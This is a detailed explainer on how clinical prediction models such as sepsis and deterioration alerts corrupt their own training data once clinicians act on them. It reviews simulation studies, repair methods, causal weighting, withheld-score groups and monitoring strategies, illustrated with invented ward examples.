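The radiotherapy policy is in the top row, and most warning systems are closest to the bottom one. Few wards meet the conditions, because their clinicians already treated some patients before they had the model and don't treat everyone it flags. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend using the table only to work out afterwards whether a model may have done harm, when nobody properly tested its effect on patients beforehand.

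A calibration check would have revealed a change in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients survived. But calibration would also have changed if the policy had helped patients. In a second theorem, van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a model that was well calibrated before deployment and leads clinicians to treat one group but not the other. It stays well calibrated only if, in each group, either treatment did not change or the treatment has no effect on the outcome. A model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has therefore not changed anyone's chance of the outcome it predicts.

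van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for making decisions. That goes a little too far, because the theorem covers only the predicted outcome. If the centre had withheld radiotherapy from the patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 40% and 60%, and the model would have remained perfectly calibrated. A hundred people would also have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did nothing for them, which is what the centre wanted in the first place. For a sepsis or deterioration alert, whose purpose is to prevent the outcome, the conclusion does hold. If 30% of the patients with a score of 30% still deteriorate after a year of alerts, and nothing else about the patients or their care has changed, the alerts have probably not prevented much.

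### How belief and cost drive the loop

Clinicians' belief in the score and the cost of acting to the patient decide which warnings they act on, and so how far the next record departs from the untreated risk. In the self-defeating example, the retrained score falls below an action's threshold probability when

effective intervention rate > 1 − threshold ÷ untreated risk.

For a group with an untreated risk of 30%, the invented thresholds give these limits:

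| Action | Threshold | Retrained score falls below it if the rate exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside review | 2% | 0.93 |
| Antibiotics | 10% | 0.67 |
| Intensive care | 25% | 0.17 |

The oscillation doesn't affect reviews, because an action would have to prevent almost every event to bring the score below 2%. Transfers to intensive care are much more vulnerable to it. If clinicians act on a third of the correct warnings and prevent just over half of the events those warnings predicted, retraining on the new records lowers the score enough to stop the transfers.

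The effective intervention rate also depends on how many clinicians trust the score. A clinician whose own estimate is 5% has to give a score of 30% a weight of at least 0.8 to justify a transfer. If clinicians trust the score that much for only 20% of patients, the effective intervention rate is 0.1 and the recorded risk is 27%. If they do so for every patient, the rate is 0.5 and the recorded risk is 15%. Ansari and colleagues also note that the bias in measured performance grows as clinicians' trust increases. When clinicians distrust the score, the data stay closer to the untreated risk, but patients who could have been helped go without the intervention.

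Even the small drop to 27% raises the weight a clinician must give the score to decide on a transfer, from 0.8 to about 0.91 (20 ÷ 22). Some clinicians who acted on the old score therefore won't act on the new one, although it is still above the threshold.

Clinicians don't trust a score equally for all patients, and this can change how the next model ranks those patients. Suppose patients with straightforward and complicated illnesses both have an untreated risk of 30%, and acting on an alert prevents half the events. If clinicians act on 80% of the straightforward cases and 40% of the complicated ones, the recorded risks are 18% and 24%. The retrained model then ranks the complicated cases higher only because clinicians acted on their alerts less often. Raising every prediction by the same proportion would not correct the ranking.

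Clinicians' trust in a model can also change without any retraining. A clinician who acts on many warnings of a 30% risk and prevents half of the events sees only 15% of the patients deteriorate, and may conclude that the score overstates risk. Balcarcel and colleagues worry that successful models will lose clinicians' trust in this way. A clinician who withdraws treatment whenever a model predicts death will see nearly every prediction come true, and may trust the model more even if some of those patients would have survived with treatment.

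## How much does retraining on those data harm the model?

The evidence comes from simulations. Researchers take old hospital records, assume how clinicians would have responded to a model's predictions, change the recorded outcomes to match, and retrain the model on the altered records. In one simulation, each retraining lowers the AUROC by less than 2%. In another, the false positive rate rises with every update. Much of the difference between these results comes from the researchers' assumptions about what clinicians do.

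### False alarms that become recorded deaths

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) was the first numerical study of the problem in medicine. It used records of 31,269 intensive care stays of at least 48 hours at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019. About 10% of the patients died.

The simulation covered one kind of self-fulfilling prediction, in which the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, the doctor believes it and switches the patient to palliative care, and the patient dies. When the simulated model instead rates a dying patient as safe, the patient gets treatment and dies anyway, so the error doesn't change the outcome.

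The simulation has five steps:

1. Train a model on the first set of records and choose a cut-off that gives a fixed false positive rate, usually 20%.
2. Run the model on the next batch of patients.
3. Whenever the model flags a patient who survived, change the record to a death with a probability equal to the clinician's trust. At 100% trust, every false alarm becomes a death.
4. Update the model on the altered records and choose a new cut-off that gives the same false positive rate on the records collected so far.
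5. Repeat with the next batch.

When clinicians fully trusted a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs, its false positive rate among separate test patients kept rising over 50 updates, while its AUROC stayed level.

The invented ward shows how both can happen. Its alert flags 40 patients who will deteriorate and 95 of the 950 who won't. If all 95 false alarms end up in the records as deteriorations, all 135 alerts look correct. The hospital then resets the cut-off to flag 10% of the patients recorded as having stayed well. All 855 of them scored below the old cut-off, so the new one must be low enough to flag about 86 of them. The alert now flags 181 of the 950 well patients, or 19%. After another round with 1,000 new patients it flags 27%, and after a third 34%. The AUROC stays the same throughout because the order of the patients never changes.

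If clinicians follow only some of the false alarms, the rate on this ward follows

next false positive rate = 10% + 90% × trust × current false positive rate.

At 50% trust it settles at about 18%, and at 80% trust at about 36%. At full trust it keeps rising until the alert flags everyone. (This assumes that the hospital sets each cut-off using only the newest patients.)

The AUROC did fall for some models. Adam and colleagues also tested a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Without a feedback loop, a forest updated every year did much better than one left unchanged since 1997. With a feedback loop and clinicians who fully trusted the model, the updated forest did worse than the unchanged one.

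Full trust is an extreme assumption, though, and Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis. If 900 of 1,000 patients would survive and the model wrongly flags 20% of them, full trust adds 180 deaths to the 100 that would have happened anyway. Long before the second update, most hospitals would notice that mortality had nearly tripled.

### Clinicians who lose trust in a bad model

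Adam and colleagues next varied how much clinicians trusted the model. When clinicians followed a constant share of false alarms, between 50% and 90%, the false positive rate rose more slowly. The researchers also simulated clinicians whose trust fell as the model made more false positives, setting trust to one minus its latest false positive rate.

With this second kind of clinician, falling trust slowed the rise for XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, but not for the random forest. The forest's cut-off rose quickly as the altered records accumulated. The researchers calculated trust by applying the new cut-off to the original training records, where a higher cut-off gives fewer false alarms, so the simulated clinicians trusted the forest more as it got worse.

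Real clinicians would probably do worse than the simulated ones, who could judge the model on unaltered records. If doctors on a ward acted on every false alarm, they would find no reason in the records to doubt the model.

### Updates and repairs

How fast the model deteriorates depends partly on how the hospital updates it. In the 2020 simulations, a small adjustment using only the newest batch of patients did the most damage, while updates using all the records, including the original unaltered ones, did the least. Refitting the model on the past year alone was among the worst methods, although earlier work on the same hospital's records had recommended it because it adapted fastest when the hospital changed its record system in 2008. The method that adapts best to changes at a hospital can therefore be one of the most vulnerable to the feedback loop.

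Adam and colleagues also tried removing suspect records before each update. They compared three ways of doing so with an ideal repair that removed exactly the altered records:

- Dropping every patient the model had flagged worked best and came closest to the ideal.
- Dropping recorded deaths at random, in proportion to how far deaths had risen, worked nearly as well.
- Dropping the flagged patients with the least confident predictions did worse than dropping at random.

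Dropping everyone works because it doesn't require knowing which records are false. But on these data it raised the AUROC even when there was no feedback loop, so some of its advantage may be unrelated to the loop.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) used neural networks in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, and in most experiments they assumed that users fully trusted the model. "Error amplification" is their name for a model's mistakes becoming labels that later versions learn from. They also tested two non-medical datasets, on income and credit, to see whether the results held outside medicine.

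The amount of harm depended heavily on the cut-off. The cut-off with the best initial F1 score, which combines precision and recall, had a false positive rate of 19%. A stricter cut-off, with a false positive rate of 9%, started with a slightly lower F1 score but gave a higher average AUROC after 2002, because fewer false alarms at the start led to fewer false labels in every later round.

Complex models were also more vulnerable. When the false positive rate started at 20%, a network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression because it could fit the false labels more closely. Without the feedback loop, the network outperformed logistic regression once it had enough data. Standard methods for preventing overfitting substantially reduced the damage. Updating more often did extra harm if each update discarded the oldest records, but not if the hospital kept them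 all.

The 2022 paper also compares more sophisticated repairs. Methods that look for mislabelled records were worse at detecting the model's own errors than random ones, and on the credit data they did no better than chance. Dropping all flagged patients again worked best on the intensive care data. The next best method weighted each record by how well it agreed with a trusted set, but it slowed learning when there was no feedback loop to correct, and it needed the most computing. The third best method, which allows for a known rate of false labels during training, needed less computing.

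### Correct warnings that become recorded survivals

In the preprint *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) assume the opposite, that models help patients. Their simulation changes the outcome from death to survival for some of the patients whose deaths the model correctly predicted. The share it changes is the effective intervention rate, which they set at values from 0 to 75%.

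Their data cover 130,000 intensive care admissions from the same Boston hospital and the Mount Sinai system in New York. They simulated three situations, the first of which was retraining. They divided the records into ten periods, trained a model on one, simulated its deployment in the next by changing the recorded outcomes, and then retrained it. They reset the cut-off each time to catch 90% of deaths.

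The final version appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023. HealthDay (2023) gives its main results:

| Situation | Loss |
|---|---|
| A model that predicts death, retrained once | 9% to 39% of specificity |
| A new model for death, built after a kidney injury model has been in use | 8% to 15% of specificity |
| Models for death and kidney injury, used at the same time | 1% to 28% of each other's "effective accuracy" |

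The specificity losses are relative. In the preprint, the largest loss after one retraining was 39%, a fall from 0.44 to 0.27. That fall would raise false alarms from 560 to 730 per 1,000 patients who would survive.

That fall came at an effective intervention rate of only 5%, which seems far too low to do so much damage. A second assumption may explain part of it. The researchers also relabelled as deaths 1% of the survivors whom the model had correctly scored as low risk, to represent patients whom staff neglected because of their low scores. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die, and the model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 44%. At a rate of 5%, clinicians save four or five of the 90 patients the model correctly flags. But relabelling 1% of the 396 survivors with correct low scores adds about four recorded deaths among low-scoring patients. To catch 90% of recorded deaths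 again, the hospital has to lower the cut-off towards these patients' scores, which also flags many more survivors.

So at the lowest rate, neglect produces about as many false labels as success does. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining can damage a model even when there is little or no neglect, but the 39% is not an estimate of the effect of success alone.

In the second situation, one model spoils the data for another. University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* gives the example of a model that helps prevent sepsis, and therefore some deaths. A team that later builds a model to predict death will find records of very sick patients who survived because of the sepsis model. The team may not know that the sepsis model was running. This can happen even if the sepsis model is never retrained.

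The third situation arises without retraining. A clinician acts on the kidney prediction, the patient's condition changes, and the prediction of death becomes out of date. Vaid and colleagues count every such prediction as invalid, although many would still have been right, so the 28% partly reflects their definition. Outdated predictions also matter less when scores are recalculated often. Pou-Prom and colleagues describe CHARTwatch, which fetches new data and recalculates every patient's risk each hour, so predictions have little time to go out of date.

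Vaid and colleagues tested two fixes for the first two situations. One gave the model an extra input recording whether clinicians had acted on a prediction for that patient. The other removed patients whose predictions had been acted on from the training data. After retraining, the fixes mostly restored the area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of accuracy, but not the lost specificity. For the later model, they helped by varying amounts when the effective intervention rate was low and made no noticeable difference when it was high.

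Models relied too heavily on the extra input and then did worse on new patients. That makes sense, because in the altered records the input marks people who were very ill and often survived. The input has no value yet for a new patient, since nobody has acted on the prediction.

### Why the labels flip in opposite directions

Adam and colleagues simulate an action that kills patients who did not need it, so false alarms turn into recorded deaths. Vaid and colleagues instead simulate an action that saves patients who did need it, so correct warnings turn into recorded survivals. Adam and colleagues exclude these averted deaths from their definition of error amplification because they consider them a separate problem that needs different methods.

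On the invented ward, the two assumptions have very different effects on the records:

| What follows the 135 alerts | Recorded deteriorations | Alerts that look correct | Recorded deteriorations that had an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 50 | 30% | 80% |
| All 95 false alarms become recorded deteriorations | 145 | 100% | 93% |
| Clinicians prevent 4 of the 40 correctly predicted | 46 | 27% | 78% |
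| Clinicians prevent 4, and 4 false alarms become recorded deteriorations | 50 | 30% | 80% |

False alarms can do more damage than prevented deteriorations, partly because they are much more common. They also make the model look better, while prevented deteriorations make it look worse.

Most deterioration alerts are meant to prevent the outcome, so Vaid's assumption is closer to how hospitals use them. But Adam's kind of label flip can happen without a death. If transfer to intensive care counts as deterioration, as it does in CHARTwatch's training label, a patient transferred as a precaution after a false alarm is recorded as having deteriorated.

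Both could easily happen on the same ward, as in the last row. Early treatment prevents four deteriorations, and four well patients go to intensive care as a precaution. Eight labels have changed, but every figure in the row is the same as in the first row. Adam and colleagues proposed testing for feedback loops by checking for a rise in the last column. Their test would detect the feedback loop in the second row but not the one in the fourth.

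### What happened when the CHARTwatch team checked

According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), Vaid and colleagues advise developers to simulate their updating plans at each hospital that will use a model. The Toronto team did much the same for CHARTwatch before deciding whether to retrain it. The results are in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, a 2025 poster by Colacci, Adam and colleagues. Adam led the 2020 and 2022 simulations.

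The team first surveyed clinicians in real time about 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts. In 36 cases the clinicians had already expected the patient to deteriorate. They agreed with 30 of the other alerts and disagreed with 34. Clinicians were more likely to act after alerts they agreed with, which supports the idea that belief in a score drives the feedback loop.

The team then simulated retraining with effective intervention rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, assuming that the model caught 70% of deteriorations. The 10% rate was closest to what they had observed. For CHARTwatch, they estimated that one retraining would lower the AUROC by less than 2%, but that the losses would add up over time. If each loss were close to two percentage points, five retrainings could lower the AUROC from 0.80 to just over 0.70.

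Even a much smaller loss could outweigh the benefit of retraining. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* estimates that benefit for a model that predicts which emergency patients need admission. Over six simulated years, a model that nobody updated had an average AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.893 for one retrained every half-year. If each retraining had also caused a lasting loss of about 0.3 percentage points, the average gain would have disappeared. The admission model does a different job from the model with the 1% loss, so this is only a rough guide, but a hospital can't dismiss a 1% loss as trivial.

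The losses may not keep adding up. If clinicians keep preventing the same share of predicted deteriorations, the recorded risk of flagged patients falls once and then stays at the lower level. Keeping the old records only slows the model's approach to that level. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) offers some theoretical support. It proves that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining quickly settles in the direction of a "stable signal", even when the model strongly influences the outcomes. In a simple linear model, the direction determines how patients rank but not how high their predicted risks are, so a hospital could end up with a stable ranking but the wrong probabilities.

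### Why the Toronto estimate is so much smaller

The Toronto figure also comes from a simulation, but the team did measure how clinicians responded, and those responses allow much less contamination than the earlier studies assumed. An alert that matches what clinicians already expect probably changes little, and they are less likely to act on one they disagree with. If correct warnings were spread across the three groups in the same proportions as all alerts, and only the 30 that clinicians newly agreed with could change care, the effective intervention rate could not exceed 30%. To reach 10%, clinicians would have to prevent a third of the deteriorations in that group. A rate of 50% looks unachievable, though an expected alert might still speed up treatment.

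The studies also measure the harm differently. Colacci and colleagues report changes in AUROC, which stayed level in Adam's logistic regression while false alarms multiplied. Vaid and colleagues report specificity at a cut-off that catches 90% of deaths, a figure that depends heavily on the few patients who died despite having the lowest scores. A 2% loss in AUROC and a 39% loss in specificity could therefore partly reflect the same damage. For a proper comparison, Colacci and colleagues would need to report how many more false alerts a retrained CHARTwatch would send at a fixed sensitivity.

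Vaid's cut-off also means that warnings could alter more of the recorded outcomes. At 90% sensitivity, clinicians get a warning they could act on for about 90% of the patients who will die. A model that catches 70% of deteriorations gives no warning for the other 30%, so its warnings don't affect those outcomes.

The harm from retraining depends on the effective intervention rate. For a patient whose untreated risk is 30%, retraining on new records alone lowers the model's estimate to 27% if the rate is 10%, which is still above the 25% threshold for intensive care. If the rate is 30%, the estimate drops to 21% and clinicians stop transferring such patients to intensive care.

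The 10% may be too low. If a model catches 70% of deteriorations and clinicians prevent a tenth of those, total deteriorations fall by 7%. But the team's evaluation of CHARTwatch estimated that deaths outside palliative care fell by about 21% compared with other wards. For deteriorations to fall by as much, clinicians would have to prevent about 30% of those the model catches. Deaths and deteriorations are different outcomes, and the 21% was very uncertain, so the two results don't contradict each other. Still, a hospital that claims a large benefit from a model's alerts can't also assume that the alerts have barely changed the model's data.

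### A repair that can make the predictions worse

Colacci and colleagues also tested a way to reduce the contamination. Before retraining, they removed from the data every patient who had an alert but did not deteriorate, because the alert might have prevented the deterioration. They report that this may help.

Removing only the good outcomes has an obvious side effect. Every flagged patient left in the new records deteriorated. Suppose the ward retrains on equal numbers of old and new records, with an effective intervention rate of 10%, so that 40 of the 135 old flagged patients deteriorated and 36 of the 135 new ones:

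| Records of flagged patients | Deteriorated | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new, no repair | 76 of 270 | 28% |
| Old and new, without new patients who had an alert but stayed well | 76 of 171 | 44% |
| Old only, after dropping all new flagged patients | 40 of 135 | 30% |

The true risk in this example is 30%, so the Toronto repair distorts the estimate more than the contamination does. The AUROC might not show this, because the flagged patients still rank above everyone else. A hospital that used the repair would need to recalibrate the model afterwards, and it could not determine the correct risk from the new records alone.

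Dropping all flagged patients avoids the bias but discards the most informative records. On the ward, it removes 14% of the new patients and about four fifths of the deteriorations. The model then learns about high-risk patients only from old records, so its predictions for them will never reflect a better treatment introduced later. Vaid and colleagues would drop only the patients whose warnings clinicians acted on, which keeps more data. But a hospital that has not recorded which warnings clinicians acted on may have to drop every flagged patient.

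### Do sceptical clinicians protect the model?

Clinicians limit the harm from retraining when they ignore false alerts. If clinicians on the hypothetical ward acted on only half of the false alarms, the false positive rate would hold at 18% instead of continuing to rise. Fewer patients would also get an action they did not need.

Clinicians' scepticism can protect the model better than a stricter cut-off. In their 2022 paper, Adam and colleagues compared two ways of halving the number of false labels at the first update. In one, the model had a false positive rate of 20% and only half of its false alarms became labels. In the other, the rate was 10% and all of its false alarms became labels. The first model deteriorated considerably less. A stricter cut-off removes only borderline mistakes, but clinicians who reject false alarms at random also catch some with high risk scores.

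When warnings are correct, acting on fewer of them protects the retraining data but lets more patients deteriorate. In Vaid's simulation, apart from the neglect, each altered label represents a patient whom clinicians saved, so the labels stay completely clean only if clinicians save nobody. If acting prevents half of the deteriorations, clinicians who act on all 40 of the ward's correct warnings prevent 20 and alter 20 labels, while those who act on half of the warnings prevent 10 and alter 10.

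The Toronto survey allows a rough estimate of the harm to patients if clinicians ignore the alerts they disagree with. CHARTwatch sends about 2.6 alerts a day, or 950 a year, and clinicians disagreed with about a third of those in the survey. In live use, 27% of alerts were correct. If the alerts clinicians doubted were correct as often as the rest, they would ignore about 87 correct alerts a year. If acting on those would have prevented a fifth of the deteriorations, about 17 preventable deteriorations would occur each year. The real number is probably lower, because clinicians are likely to doubt false alerts more often than correct ones. But even a few preventable deteriorations are a lot of harm to accept for cleaner training data, especially when the hospital could instead record which alerts changed a patient's care.

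## How can a model be updated without learning its own effects?

A hospital that records which alerts changed a patient's care can begin to separate the model's effects from other changes. But the records can still mislead whoever retrains the model, because clinicians choose which patients to treat.

### Recording what clinicians did

For each alert, a useful log contains the score, the model version, who saw the alert and when, whether that person already suspected a problem, whether they agreed, and what they did next. The times matter because an antibiotic order placed ten minutes before an alert can't be a response to it. The log should also cover patients without an alert, since clinicians treat many of them too.

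With such a log, developers could train the next model only on patients whom nobody treated. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) warn in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* that this isn't enough. Suppose 1,000 patients have a score of 30%. If nobody acts, the half who look ill have a 50% risk and the half who look well have a 10% risk. Clinicians act on 80% of those who look ill and 20% of those who look well, and acting halves the risk.

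| | Clinicians acted | Clinicians did not act |
|---|---|---|
| Looks ill | 400 patients, 100 events (25%) | 100 patients, 50 events (50%) |
| Looks well | 100 patients, 5 events (5%) | 400 patients, 40 events (10%) |
| All | 500 patients, 105 events (21%) | 500 patients, 90 events (18%) |

The treated patients did worse than the untreated ones, although treatment halved everyone's risk. A model trained on all 1,000 patients would estimate the risk at 19.5%, and one trained only on the untreated patients would estimate it at 18%. The risk would have been 30% if no one had been treated, so leaving out the treated patients makes the estimate slightly worse.

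It's also impossible to tell from a log how much the score influenced a decision. A doctor who sees an alert, talks to the nurse, examines the patient and orders antibiotics may not know what they would have done without the alert. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider the score's influence hard to measure even when a hospital records every decision.

### Predicting the risk without the action

A model that ignores treatment can make dangerous mistakes. Hatherley and Sparrow, in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, describe a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as having a low risk of death. These patients did have a low death rate in the data, but doctors had been giving them more intensive care because asthma made them vulnerable.

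Causal methods try to estimate two risks for each patient, one if clinicians act and one if they don't. Inverse probability weighting, one such method, gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for someone like them. In the example, one in five of the patients who looked ill went untreated, so each of those 100 untreated patients counts as five. Four in five of the patients who looked well went untreated, so each of those 400 counts as 1.25. The weighted total is 300 events among 1,000 patients, which gives the correct untreated risk of 30%. The same calculation for the treated patients gives 15%.

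A clinician who sees both figures learns that acting would lower the risk by 15 percentage points, which an ordinary risk score doesn't show. The method depends on two assumptions. One is that, among patients with the same recorded data, no other factor influences both whether clinicians act and how the patients do.

The other assumption, called positivity, is that every kind of patient has some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. If clinicians treat everyone with a score above 60%, there are no untreated patients in that range to weight more heavily. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, point out that violations of this assumption become more likely as a model becomes more accurate.

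The assumption about unmeasured reasons may fail because clinicians know things about their patients that the data don't record. If nobody had recorded which patients looked ill, developers would see 1,000 similar patients, half of them treated. Weighting would count each untreated patient twice and again give 18%, and developers could not detect the mistake from the data.

Clinicians also commonly have information that isn't in the model's data. In the Toronto comparison of clinicians with a model, patients the model rated high-risk did worse if their clinicians had also been worried, which suggests that the worry reflected information the model lacked. That information makes clinicians' judgement valuable to patients but the causal estimate less reliable. A hospital can reduce the problem cheaply by asking staff to record whether a patient looks ill or worries them, though one tick-box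 won't capture everything a nurse notices.

Older records help only if little else has changed, because a drop in the recorded risk could come from successful treatment or from healthier patients. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* explains that naive updating treats every such change as a change in the patients. Distinguishing the two causes usually requires measuring patients more often, including after treatment.

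Hardt offers a way to estimate the feedback from two successive retrainings, if the recorded risk changes in proportion to the score. In the earlier example, where clinicians acted on a share of patients equal to twice the score, successive versions of the model gave scores of 30%, 21% and 23.7%. When the score fell by 9 points, the next recorded risk rose by 2.7 points, so each extra point on the score lowers the next recorded risk by 0.3 points. A score of 30% therefore lowered the recorded risk by 9 points, and adding those 9 points back to the recorded 21% gives the untreated risk of 30%.

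The same calculation fails badly if every clinician stops acting below 25%. The versions then give 30%, 21% and 30%, and the calculation puts the untreated risk at 51%. It can also fail if the patients change between updates, which is the usual reason for updating.

A hospital could instead specify what staff must do at each score, so that developers know how the score affects treatment. Doing so would take away the discretion that lets clinicians reject a bad prediction. It may also change the model's legal status. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues note that a score that prescribes treatment would count as a medical device in the United Kingdom, so developers there often design scores only to inform clinicians.

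### Withholding the score from a random group

If chance decides which patients go without a score, clinicians' private knowledge can't bias the choice. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. Shortly before an update is due, choose some patients at random.
2. Don't calculate a score for them, and treat them according to the best practice without one.
3. Fit the new model to their data and outcomes.
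4. Use the new model for everyone else until the next update, then choose a new group.

The group should come late in the period so that its data are recent. These patients still receive care, so their outcomes show the risk under usual practice without a score.

Choosing the size of the group involves a trade-off. A larger group gives a more accurate model, but more patients go without a score. If n of N patients are in the group, the total cost is

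total cost = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n),

where k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n patients. The cost can simply be the chance of a bad outcome. Suppose k₂(n) = c + a ÷ n, so that more data always help but help less and less. The total is then lowest when

n = √(a × N ÷ (k₁ − c)).

The best size for the group of patients left without a score is smaller when they lose more by not having one, and larger when the model needs more data to become accurate.

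In an invented example, a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 5% would deteriorate without a score and 4.6% with a perfectly fitted one. A model trained on 500 patients would be no better than having no score, which makes a equal to 2. The best size for the group without a score is then about 2,240 patients, or 22% of the total. That group has about seven more deteriorations than it would with the new score, and the new score prevents about 24 among the other 7,760 patients. A network with a million patients would need a group of about 22,400, only 2.2% of the total. A single ward would therefore have to withhold the score from a large share of its patients, which hospitals could avoid by pooling their data.

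Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply their method to ASPRE, a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. Women at high risk can take aspirin to prevent it. For about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimate that the best group size is 10,271 women (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438). A second method, which makes fewer assumptions about how the model improves with data, gives 13,313. The expected totals are 8,172 and 8,164 cases of pre-eclampsia, so changing the group size by a few thousand women hardly affects the result. Making the group too large is usually safer than making it too small, because harm can rise steeply when the model has too little data.

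By the paper's figures, going without the score would lead to roughly 15 to 35 extra cases among the 10,271 women. The exact numbers are doubtful because the text gives the risk remaining with aspirin as 63%, but the formula uses 37%.

The ethical objection is that these women bear a risk so that others can have a better score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that withholding scores limits the harm to a small group, whereas the alternatives make the score inaccurate for everybody. They prove that, under their assumptions, the total excess cost of withholding scores can grow more slowly than the number of patients, so that with a thousand times as many patients it would be about a hundred times as large. If the hospital never updates the model, or updates it naively, the excess cost grows at least as fast as the number of patients. They accept that their reply fails where withholding even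 one patient's score would be unacceptable.

The strength of the objection depends on whether the score helps patients. For many scores, no randomised trial has shown a benefit, so nobody knows whether the held-out patients lose anything. Comparing them with the other patients would be such a trial. The objection is much stronger for an alert that clearly saves lives, but such an alert also contaminates the data most. A hospital in this position could hold out a smaller group and use it to correct the overall level of the predictions, without refitting the whole model.

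Withholding the score may not remove all of its influence. Doctors who have learned from a year of alerts which patients to worry about will also use that knowledge on patients whose scores are withheld. Lasting knowledge of this kind is part of usual practice. If it would fade without the alerts, the hospital could assign whole teams to work with or without the score, but it would need to check that the teams' patients are similar.

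### Monitoring a model that changes care

A hospital needs to know whether a model has become less accurate before deciding to update it. Ordinary monitoring can't show this, because a model whose warnings prevent bad outcomes appears to be getting worse.

Feng and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, the clinician either books an early follow-up appointment or discharges the patient without one. Checking the model only on patients without an appointment is misleading if clinicians book appointments for the patients with the highest scores. The remaining flagged patients have a lower risk, so the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who return, looks too low. The remaining unflagged patients also have a lower risk, so the share who stay out of hospital looks too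 high.

Their solution combines weighting with a CUSUM chart, a running total that engineers use to detect faults in a process. Suppose 30% of flagged patients are expected to return if they have no appointment. Each flagged patient who stays well adds 0.3 to the total, and each who returns subtracts 0.7. These roughly cancel out while the model works as expected. If only 20% would return, the total rises by an average of 0.1 per patient, or 30 after 300 patients. An alarm sounds when the total passes a set limit. The chart weights each recorded return by how unusual the patient's treatment was, to allow for the model's effects.

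Feng and colleagues compare three things a hospital could monitor:

- Average predictive values are easy to interpret, but they can hide a problem in one group of patients.
- Predictive values for chosen subgroups can reveal such a problem, but only if the hospital chose the right subgroups.
- Checking whether predictions are too extreme, such as 80% for patients whose real risk is 60%, is harder to interpret but doesn't require weighting.

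They simulated each method with ordinary records and with data in which chance partly decided the treatment. In each simulation, the risk suddenly changed after 500 patients. Monitoring that ignored the model's effects was erratic. It gave the fastest alarm when the risk changed for everyone, largely because the positive predictive value had already dropped when clinicians started using the model, but it was among the slowest in some other cases. Of the methods that accounted for those effects, checking for extreme predictions consistently detected the change best.

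Randomising treatment sped up detection when the change affected patients with an appointment, who were less common in ordinary records, but slowed it when the change affected those without one. Feng and colleagues conclude that checking ordinary records for extreme predictions would be a reasonable strategy for this model. But their simulated clinicians based their decisions only on recorded information. On a ward where nurses and doctors know much more than is recorded, the strategy could give false alarms or miss a real decline.

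These methods assume that the hospital knows its model affects outcomes. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose a way to check, called intervention testing. Before building a model, researchers give each case a "yes" or "no" prediction at random and then compare the outcomes of the two groups. Because the predictions are unrelated to the cases, any difference beyond chance must come from the predictions.

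If the share with the outcome is α₀ after a "no" and α₁ after a "yes", the minimum number of cases in each group is

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] ÷ [2(α₀ − α₁)²],

where 3.841 is the cut-off for statistical significance at the 5% level. Detecting a fall from 30% to 21% takes about 180 patients per group. Detecting a fall from 5% to 4.6%, the effect in the hospital example, takes about 22,000. At these sizes the expected difference only just reaches significance, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about twice as many patients.

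Gower-Winter and Krempl call effects too small to detect with the available cases "regions of indistinguishability". Many wards would be in such a region. A test that finds no effect there doesn't show that retraining is safe, because a small effect can build up over several updates. The simplest version of the test also assumes that predictions affect everyone equally, so an alert that helps some patients and harms others could appear to have no effect.

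Random predictions would be hard to justify on a ward because a false negative could reassure staff about a dying patient. Clinicians would also soon notice that the alerts were meaningless and stop responding. Randomly showing or withholding a real score avoids both problems, and the hospital can also use data from the patients whose scores were withheld to retrain the model.

### Using agreements and overrides as labels

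Developers can also use clinicians' responses to alerts as training data. They label an alert as correct if a doctor confirms that the patient has sepsis, and as false if the doctor overrides it. They can then train a second model to predict overrides, and use it to hold back alerts that clinicians would probably reject.

These labels can reflect knowledge that is missing from the record. A doctor may override an alert because the patient's pulse is always fast, or because the patient has just climbed the stairs. The labels are also recorded before treatment changes the outcome, so a confirmed alert still counts as correct even if treatment then prevents the deterioration.

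A clinician's response to an alert reflects the clinician's habits and workload as well as the patient's condition. Suppose 30% of alerts are correct, both by day and at night. By day, doctors confirm 80% of the correct alerts and 20% of the false ones, or 38 of every 100 alerts. At night, tired doctors dismiss half of all alerts without reading them and treat the rest as they would by day, so they confirm only 19 of every 100. A model trained with these responses as labels would estimate that night-time patients have half the risk. It would then send fewer alerts at night, when fewer staff are present to notice a problem without an alert. This pattern is plausible, since clinicians who used TREWS dismissed more alerts in the evening and at night.

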